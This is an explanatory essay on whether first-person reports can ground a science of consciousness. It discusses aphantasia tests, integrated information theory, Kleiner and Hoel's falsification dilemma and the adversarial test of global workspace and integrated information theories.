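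Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested 15 people with aphantasia in 2018 and compared them with about 200 others. Their test used binocular rivalry, in which a viewer sees two pictures alternate, as Logothetis's monkeys reported. If one eye sees green vertical lines and the other red horizontal ones, imagining the green lines beforehand makes most people more likely to see green first. In the people with aphantasia, imagining a pattern had almost no effect on which one they saw first. A participant could have named the colour she had been told to imagine, so the researchers mixed in displays that were half red and half green, with no rivalry, to catch anyone who did this.

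This test still depends on reports, because only the subject knows whether she saw red or green first. But that question is easy, so the experimenters were checking a kind of report that people find difficult against one that they rarely get wrong.

Other tests need no report. In 2021, Marcus Wicken, Keogh and Pearson measured sweating in 22 people with aphantasia and 24 others. Frightening pictures affected both groups similarly, but frightening stories, read in the dark, had much less effect on the people with aphantasia. In 2022, Lachlan Kay and colleagues studied pupils, which shrink in bright light. In 42 people with ordinary imagery, pupils also shrank more when people imagined bright shapes than when they imagined dark ones. The researchers found no sign of this in 18 people with aphantasia, although their pupils responded normally to real shapes. Their pupils also widened when the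 task got harder, which suggests that they were trying.

Mckilliam thinks the best explanation of these results is a distinct kind of brain processing that produces the experience of imagery and also affects rivalry, pupils and fear. If so, psychologists can use the tests to question an individual's report. Suppose a man claims vivid images, but imagining has no effect on his rivalry, his pupils or his reaction to stories. To illustrate with invented numbers, say that only 1 per cent of people who claim imagery are mistaken, and that each test comes out negative for 90 per cent of people without imagery and 20 per cent of people with it. One negative result is 4.5 times as likely if he has no imagery, and three independent ones are 4.5³, or about 91 times, as likely. The odds that he is mistaken rise from 1:99 to about 91:99, a probability of 48 per cent. A fourth independent negative result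 would make it more likely than not that he is mistaken.

A harder case is the opposite one, a woman who denies having any images but passes all three tests. She may be wrong about her experience, or she may be right and have unconscious imagery. Bence Nanay takes the second possibility seriously, partly because of a 2019 experiment in which people who tried not to imagine a red apple were as likely to see red first as people who imagined it. Mckilliam answers that if unconscious imagery exists, there should be a third group of people whose brains or abilities differ from those of both people with ordinary imagery and people with aphantasia. If a thorough search finds no such group, the woman is probably mistaken. If it finds one, researchers can check whether she belongs to it.

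However, when Zoë Pounder and colleagues gave Shepard and Metzler's rotation task to people who scored below 32 on the questionnaire in 2022, their response times increased with the angle, just as in people with vivid imagery. People who score below 20 might show a different pattern, or people with aphantasia may solve the problem in some other way, as they often say they do. Keogh and colleagues found some support for the second possibility in 2021. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones, but people with aphantasia did not show this difference, which suggests that they were not storing the lines as pictures.

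A 2025 brain-scanning study by Ming Meng, Pearson and colleagues is harder to interpret. They recorded activity in the primary visual cortex while people tried to imagine striped patterns. A computer could identify the pattern equally well for people with and without aphantasia. But in people with aphantasia, the activity didn't resemble the activity when they looked at the stripes, and it was informative on the wrong side of the brain. If any image-related activity in the visual cortex counts as imagery, these people have imagery that they don't experience. If the activity has to resemble that of seeing, they have no imagery and their reports are correct. Under Mckilliam's method, researchers should find out which definition picks out a real kind of process, which they haven't yet done.

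### Three imperfect witnesses

The sceptic can still ask where the error rates of 90 and 20 per cent would come from, since researchers would have to test people with and without imagery and would need reports to tell which were which. But they don't have to assume that the reports are accurate. Statisticians often evaluate medical tests without a perfect test to compare them with, by studying how often several imperfect tests agree.

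Suppose that reports, the rivalry test and the pupil test each sort people into those with imagery and those without. Reports agree with rivalry for 77 per cent of people, reports agree with pupils for 68 per cent, and rivalry agrees with pupils for 62 per cent. Let R, V and P stand for how far each measure is above chance, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for perfection, so that a measure that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.6. If the three make their errors independently, and equally often in both groups, each pair's agreement gives an equation:

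RV = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54

RP = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36

VP = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives R² = 0.81, so R is 0.9 and the reports are right for 95 per cent of people. The rivalry test is right for 80 per cent and the pupil test for 70 per cent. The calculation works even though none of the three is perfect and nobody knows the truth about any individual.

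The equations also hold if all three scores are negative, in which case the reports would be right for only 5 per cent of people. To rule this out, researchers have to assume that people are right about their imagery more often than not. This assumption is close to Michel's principle that people can usually tell what they are conscious of, and few sceptics would deny it. So scientists can estimate how often introspection goes wrong without already having an accurate measure of experience.

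A stronger objection is that the calculation shows how well the three measures agree about some condition they all reflect, but can't show that the condition is an experience. If rivalry and pupils depend on a process that sometimes runs without experience, people who accurately report having no images will seem to be reporting inaccurately. Blindsight poses the same problem. Researchers could add brain scans, bets and reaction times to what GY says, but they would still have to decide whether the measures that agree with his guesses or those that agree with his denials track experience. Mckilliam thinks the best explanation of all the evidence will eventually decide this. He may be right, but so far each camp prefers its own explanation.

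Errors that everybody makes are even harder to find. Suppose people's mental images are blurred at the edges, but introspection makes everyone think they are sharp. Everyone's reports would then agree and be wrong. Binocular rivalry and pupil-response tests would not reveal the error, because researchers learned how to interpret those tests by comparing people whose reports differ.

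## Can a scientific theory rest on first-person data?

If introspection misled everyone in the same way, as it might about the edges of mental images, theories of consciousness could include the mistake. The harm would depend on what theorists used first-person data for.

Theorists can use first-person data in three ways. Suppose Ruth sees a green afterimage, and a theory links seeing colours to activity in some area at the back of the brain. Her afterimage is one of the things the theory has to explain. Her report of it can also test the theory, for instance if the theory and a scan of her brain lead researchers to expect her to say "red". Finally, a theorist can examine his own experience, decide that all experience must have some feature he finds there, and build a theory on that premise.

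If Ruth misreports one afterimage, researchers testing a theory get one misleading result and can ask other people. A false premise about all experience is more serious, because it casts doubt on everything a theorist derives from it.

### Explaining and testing

Since about 1990, neuroscientists have looked for the neural correlates of consciousness. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021) defines these as the smallest set of brain mechanisms that is enough for a particular experience. Researchers find them by comparing cases in which someone has an experience with cases in which they don't. Logothetis, for example, compared the activity of monkeys' brain cells with the monkeys' reports of which picture they saw. Others compare the brains of dreaming and dreamless sleepers, and usually have to wake the sleepers to ask whether they were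 dreaming.

Such research tries to explain why an experience is present or absent, and it uses reports to tell whether one occurred. It does not require assumptions about what all experiences are like. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) describe many theories of consciousness as attempts to explain why an experience accompanies some processes and not others. Some theorists also ask what makes one experience differ from another, though less thoroughly. Theorists therefore mostly need to know only whether a person saw something, which people can usually report well, although blindsight is an exception. The principles that Chalmers hopes will connect experience with the brain would rest on reports in the same way.

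### Starting from experience

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is the clearest case of a theory with premises about experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* with the claim that experience exists, which they regard as irrefutable because doubting that you are having an experience is itself an experience. Then, "drawing on introspection and reason", they list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has.

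Their example of an experience is waking from dreamless sleep and seeing a white wall, a bed and one's own body. They turn each property of experience into a requirement on the physical system that supports it. In their view, to exist physically is to have causal power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them.

| Property of every experience | On waking | Requirement on the physical system |
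|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for the one who has it | The room appears to me | The system must have causal power over itself |
| Information: it is specific | The wall is a wall, and white | Its present state must single out a particular cause and effect within the system |
| Integration: it is a single whole | I don't see the left side separately from the right | It must have causal power that its parts would lose if they were separated |
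| Exclusion: it has definite borders | I see the scene in front of me but not the wall behind my head | It must be one definite set of units, the set that loses most when divided |
| Composition: it has structure | My body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Groups of its units must have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

Two switches can illustrate the integration requirement. Every second, each switch moves to the position the other was in a second earlier. Cutting the connection between them makes this impossible. But if each switch instead keeps its own position, cutting the connection makes no difference. The first pair has some integrated information, written φ, and the second has none. To calculate φ for a larger system, one finds the cut that makes the least difference and measures that difference.

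The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical to the full structure of causes and effects in such a system. The total amount of that structure, Φ, is the quantity of consciousness. This would explain why the cerebellum, which has far more neurons than the cerebral cortex, seems to contribute little to experience. Its neurons form separate modules and signal mostly in one direction, so its Φ is low. Φ should also fall in dreamless sleep, and in experiments, rough substitutes for it do fall.

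### Can a few people speak for every experience?

A few theorists have examined their own experience and concluded that every possible experience, including those of infants and bats, has five properties. Trained observers at Cornell and Würzburg disagreed about whether people think without images, so there is reason to doubt the theorists' much broader conclusion.

Albantakis and colleagues argue, without relying on a count of cases, that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that is not a single whole ends up imagining two experiences, each a whole. This protects the premise, but partly by deciding how to count experiences. If any divided experience counts as two, nobody could ever find a counterexample, and the premise gives very little information about what experience is like.

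The requirement on physical systems is a much stronger claim. Everyone can agree that an experience contains what it contains and nothing else, but it doesn't follow that among overlapping sets of brain cells, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. If a small part of Ruth's visual cortex had a faint experience of its own, she couldn't discover this by attending to her own experience. Albantakis and colleagues themselves call the step from the properties to the requirements an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction.

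In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) similarly argued that an earlier version of the theory relied on a principle nobody had justified. He also constructed a deliberately trivial theory that he thought explained the evidence equally well. If he is right, findings about the cerebellum and sleep give little support to the premises.

Albantakis and colleagues also say that their list is complete. They leave out space, time, a sense of self and mood, because people can conceive of experiences without them and have had such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. To know that, they have to trust what dreamers and meditators remember. If the list were missing an essential property, their requirements would be too weak and they might count unconscious systems as conscious.

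Ellia and colleagues, who include Tononi, reply that a science of experience has to start with introspection and reason, since without them nobody would know there was anything to explain. They think people who accept only reports have the order backwards, because we can say we see something when we see it, but it makes no sense to conclude that we must be seeing it because we say so.

Ellia and colleagues admit that introspection is limited. People can attend to only a little at a time, attending changes the experience somewhat, and nobody can break the look of black into parts. So they begin with the feeling of space, which they consider the easiest to analyse. If a researcher briefly flashes dozens of ovals on a dark screen, you can say that there were many, but not where each one was. A researcher who goes only by reports will conclude that you saw a few ovals and a general impression.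 Ellia and colleagues answer that you couldn't see two ovals as far apart without experiencing all the places between them. A sceptic could reply that an experience might present two ovals as far apart without including the places between them, just as a story can say that a village is ten miles away without describing the road.

The reply is convincing about what a theory has to explain, but it doesn't show that the authors have described all experience correctly. One reason for caution is their own report that people who lose half of their experienced space after a stroke often notice nothing wrong. These patients may be right about the experience they have now, but they don't learn from introspection that the space used to be twice as large.

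### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Ellia and colleagues also describe two simulated networks that were equally good at fixating a target, so a researcher who judged by behaviour would treat them alike. Neighbouring units were connected to each other in only one of the networks. According to the theory, only the network with these connections has the kind of structure that could make space feel extended.

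Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that nearly every theory of consciousness faces this difficulty. To test a theory, a researcher compares the experience it predicts from what is going on inside the brain with the experience the researcher infers from what the person says or does. If the theory predicts that Ruth is seeing a cat, nobody can tell whether it is right until she gives some sign of what she sees.

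Let *i* stand for the internal data, such as a brain scan, and *r* for the report.

1. Any informative theory makes at least two predictions that can't both be true. Suppose the theory predicts green from internal data *i*₁ and red from *i*₂.
2. If internal data and reports can vary independently, there could be one system that has *i*₁ inside and says "green", and another that has *i*₂ inside and also says "green".
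3. The researcher infers from the reports that both see green, but the theory predicts that the second sees red.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other report. So either researchers never infer the right experience from a report, or some possible system refutes the theory.

Kleiner and Hoel don't consider such systems far-fetched. Engineers can replace a network that has feedback loops with one that has none but gives the same outputs, and a computer could in principle imitate a brain's responses.

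A theorist can keep her predictions about experience from conflicting with inferences from people's reports by tying the predictions to the reports. Suppose she says that people are conscious of exactly the information that is available for them to report. Her predictions and the inferences would then agree whatever happened in the laboratory, so no experiment could count against her theory. Kleiner and Hoel place behaviourism in this category, and arguably Dennett's theory too.

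*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies this to a critic who said that a theory's predictions should change along with the researcher's inferences whenever the system is replaced. The predictions and inferences could then never disagree, so the theory would be impossible to test.

### Which reports count?

One reply is to test theories only on human beings. Kleiner and Hoel object that when a theory implied that an octopus felt nothing, researchers would have to ignore the octopus if it behaved as if it were in pain. They add that internal data and reports may vary independently even in humans, especially when experimenters disturb part of the brain with magnetic pulses.

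But researchers needn't treat all reports alike. If a tape recorder plays Ruth saying "I see green", nobody would take this to refute the view that tape recorders see nothing. Ruth's own words are evidence because of what usually causes people to say them. A machine built to say "green" whatever happens inside it is more like the tape recorder than like Ruth. Octopuses, and machines that work somewhat like brains, are less clear cases. Researchers who discount their behaviour need a reason other than the theory they are testing.

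*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) makes the related point that evidence can refute a theory of consciousness only relative to a fixed way of inferring experience. Researchers who interpret reports differently can disagree about whether the same results refute the theory.

Another reply is that the argument would also refute theories of temperature. Kleiner and Hoel answer that physicists have two independent measurements, one of the molecules' motion and one from a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. They say that in consciousness research, the physical state of the brain determines both the scan and the report.

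The contrast seems overstated, since a thermometer also responds to moving molecules. If Ruth's seeing green is a process in her brain, and that process makes her say "green", then her report depends on her experience much as the reading depends on the temperature. But this dependence is hard to show. In *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, Baetu (2023) points out that when brain damage removes both awareness and some ability, the loss of awareness may have caused the loss of ability, or the damage may have caused both. To find out, researchers would have to change consciousness independently, and it isn't clear how they could.

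Supporters of integrated information theory could say that its fit with experience makes such tests less important. Kleiner and Hoel reply that this would work only if the theory followed uniquely from experience, and they cite Tim Bayne and others who hold that it doesn't. The fact that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failure doesn't help much either, because on Kleiner and Hoel's argument a failure can be found for every kind of report.

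### A test that both sides designed

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large role in this. Supporters of integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on areas at the back. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

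The 256 participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and pressed a button when a particular target appeared. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy.

Each theory passed some tests. Researchers could tell faces from objects using activity at either the front or the back of the brain. But the workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern in the planned analysis. The prefrontal recordings also gave little or no information about which way a face was turned. Tononi's side had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible,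 but the researchers found only brief synchrony. They had few electrodes in the earliest visual areas, though, so they may have missed some synchrony.

The participants never described what they saw. The researchers assumed that anyone looking straight at a clear picture is conscious of it, and a separate experiment with a surprise memory test supported this. The assumption is reasonable for whether people saw the face, but less secure for details. In the electrode recordings, information about the direction of a face appeared weakly at the back of the brain when the picture appeared, but it faded after about half a second, even when the face stayed longer. Ferrante and colleagues regard this as a problem for integrated information theory, because the direction was part of what people consciously saw. A supporter of the theory could answer that people stopped experiencing the direction once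 they had registered it. To settle this, researchers would have to ask the participants, and people who expect the question may look at the faces differently.

The researchers also concede that they tested where and when the brain produces experience because the mathematical core of each theory is difficult to test directly. Tononi could therefore give up the prediction about synchrony and keep all five premises. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories.

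### Is it science?

Early results from this test appeared in June 2023, and press coverage of them angered many researchers. That September, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reports that the signatories feared the theory's influence on clinical and ethical questions, while their critics feared that the accusation would damage the whole field.

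The New York Times (2025) reports two of the signatories' complaints, that the theory implies plants might be slightly conscious and that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. A surprising implication may be true, so the one about plants doesn't refute the theory. But plants can't report anything, so the claim that they might be slightly conscious depends entirely on the theory's premises about experience and the inference from those premises to physical systems.

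*What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' case at length. Its authors include Dennett and Michael Cohen, who argued in 2011 that a theory of consciousness is scientific only if it is based on functions, such as attention and memory, and on what people can access. By that standard, a theory that starts from how experience is in itself can't be scientific, however accurate its predictions are.

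Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, answered that their theory starts from consciousness and accounts for it in objective, testable terms. They blamed the attack on a crisis among those who explain consciousness through what the brain computes. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, critically examined the charge of pseudoscience and considered what the field could learn from the clash.

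Cohen and Dennett's standard seems too strict, because scientists can take a hypothesis from anywhere, including introspection, as long as they test what follows from it. The critics have a stronger case against calling the premises irrefutable. If nothing can count against the premises, every failed prediction has to be blamed on something else, such as the choice of brain area, and successful predictions don't support them either. Tononi's side could treat the five properties as hypotheses that might be wrong. The theory would still make the same predictions, but it could no longer claim to be certain.

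More experiments may not settle the dispute. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that researchers' limited access to experience makes it hard to choose between theories, whether by testing them or by gradually improving measurements. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, sets out a plan for testing the two theories on monkeys and mice. Scientists can record from single cells more easily in these animals than in people, but they will have to infer what the animals experience without verbal reports.

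### One world or many?

Ellia and colleagues want an objective explanation of something subjective. The philosopher Christian List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that subjective facts fit badly into a single objective world. He lists four claims that seem plausible on their own:

- Every conscious subject has first-person facts, such as the fact that I am now having a certain experience.
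- There is more than one conscious subject.
- All the facts in a world can hold together.
- There is only one world.

Suppose Ruth's whole experience at this moment includes a green square and her friend's does not. Ruth can truly think "I am having this experience", and her friend can truly think the same about his. But nobody could truly think both, since no one has two complete experiences at once. If these are both first-person facts, they can't both hold in one coherent world. So either there are no first-person facts, there are no other subjects, the world is incoherent, or each subject has a world of their own.

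The obvious objection is that "Ruth is having this experience" and "her friend is having that one" can both be true, and that the first-person facts only restate these facts. List answers that the first-person facts depend on which of the two you are, while the facts about Ruth and her friend do not. He draws on Thomas Nagel's observation that even a complete description of the world and everyone in it would leave out which of those people I am.

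A hiker with a perfect map who doesn't know where she is on it lacks a first-person fact, but the mapmaker didn't need that fact to draw the hills correctly. Similarly, a psychologist testing a theory needs to know that Ruth saw green at noon, not that "I" did, so she can use Ruth's report without deciding which of List's claims to reject.

List's argument matters more to someone who wants a theory to explain the first-person facts themselves. Albantakis and colleagues say every experience exists for the one who has it. If their theory were correct, it would give the complete structure of Ruth's experience and of her friend's, but Ruth would still need something else to know which was hers.
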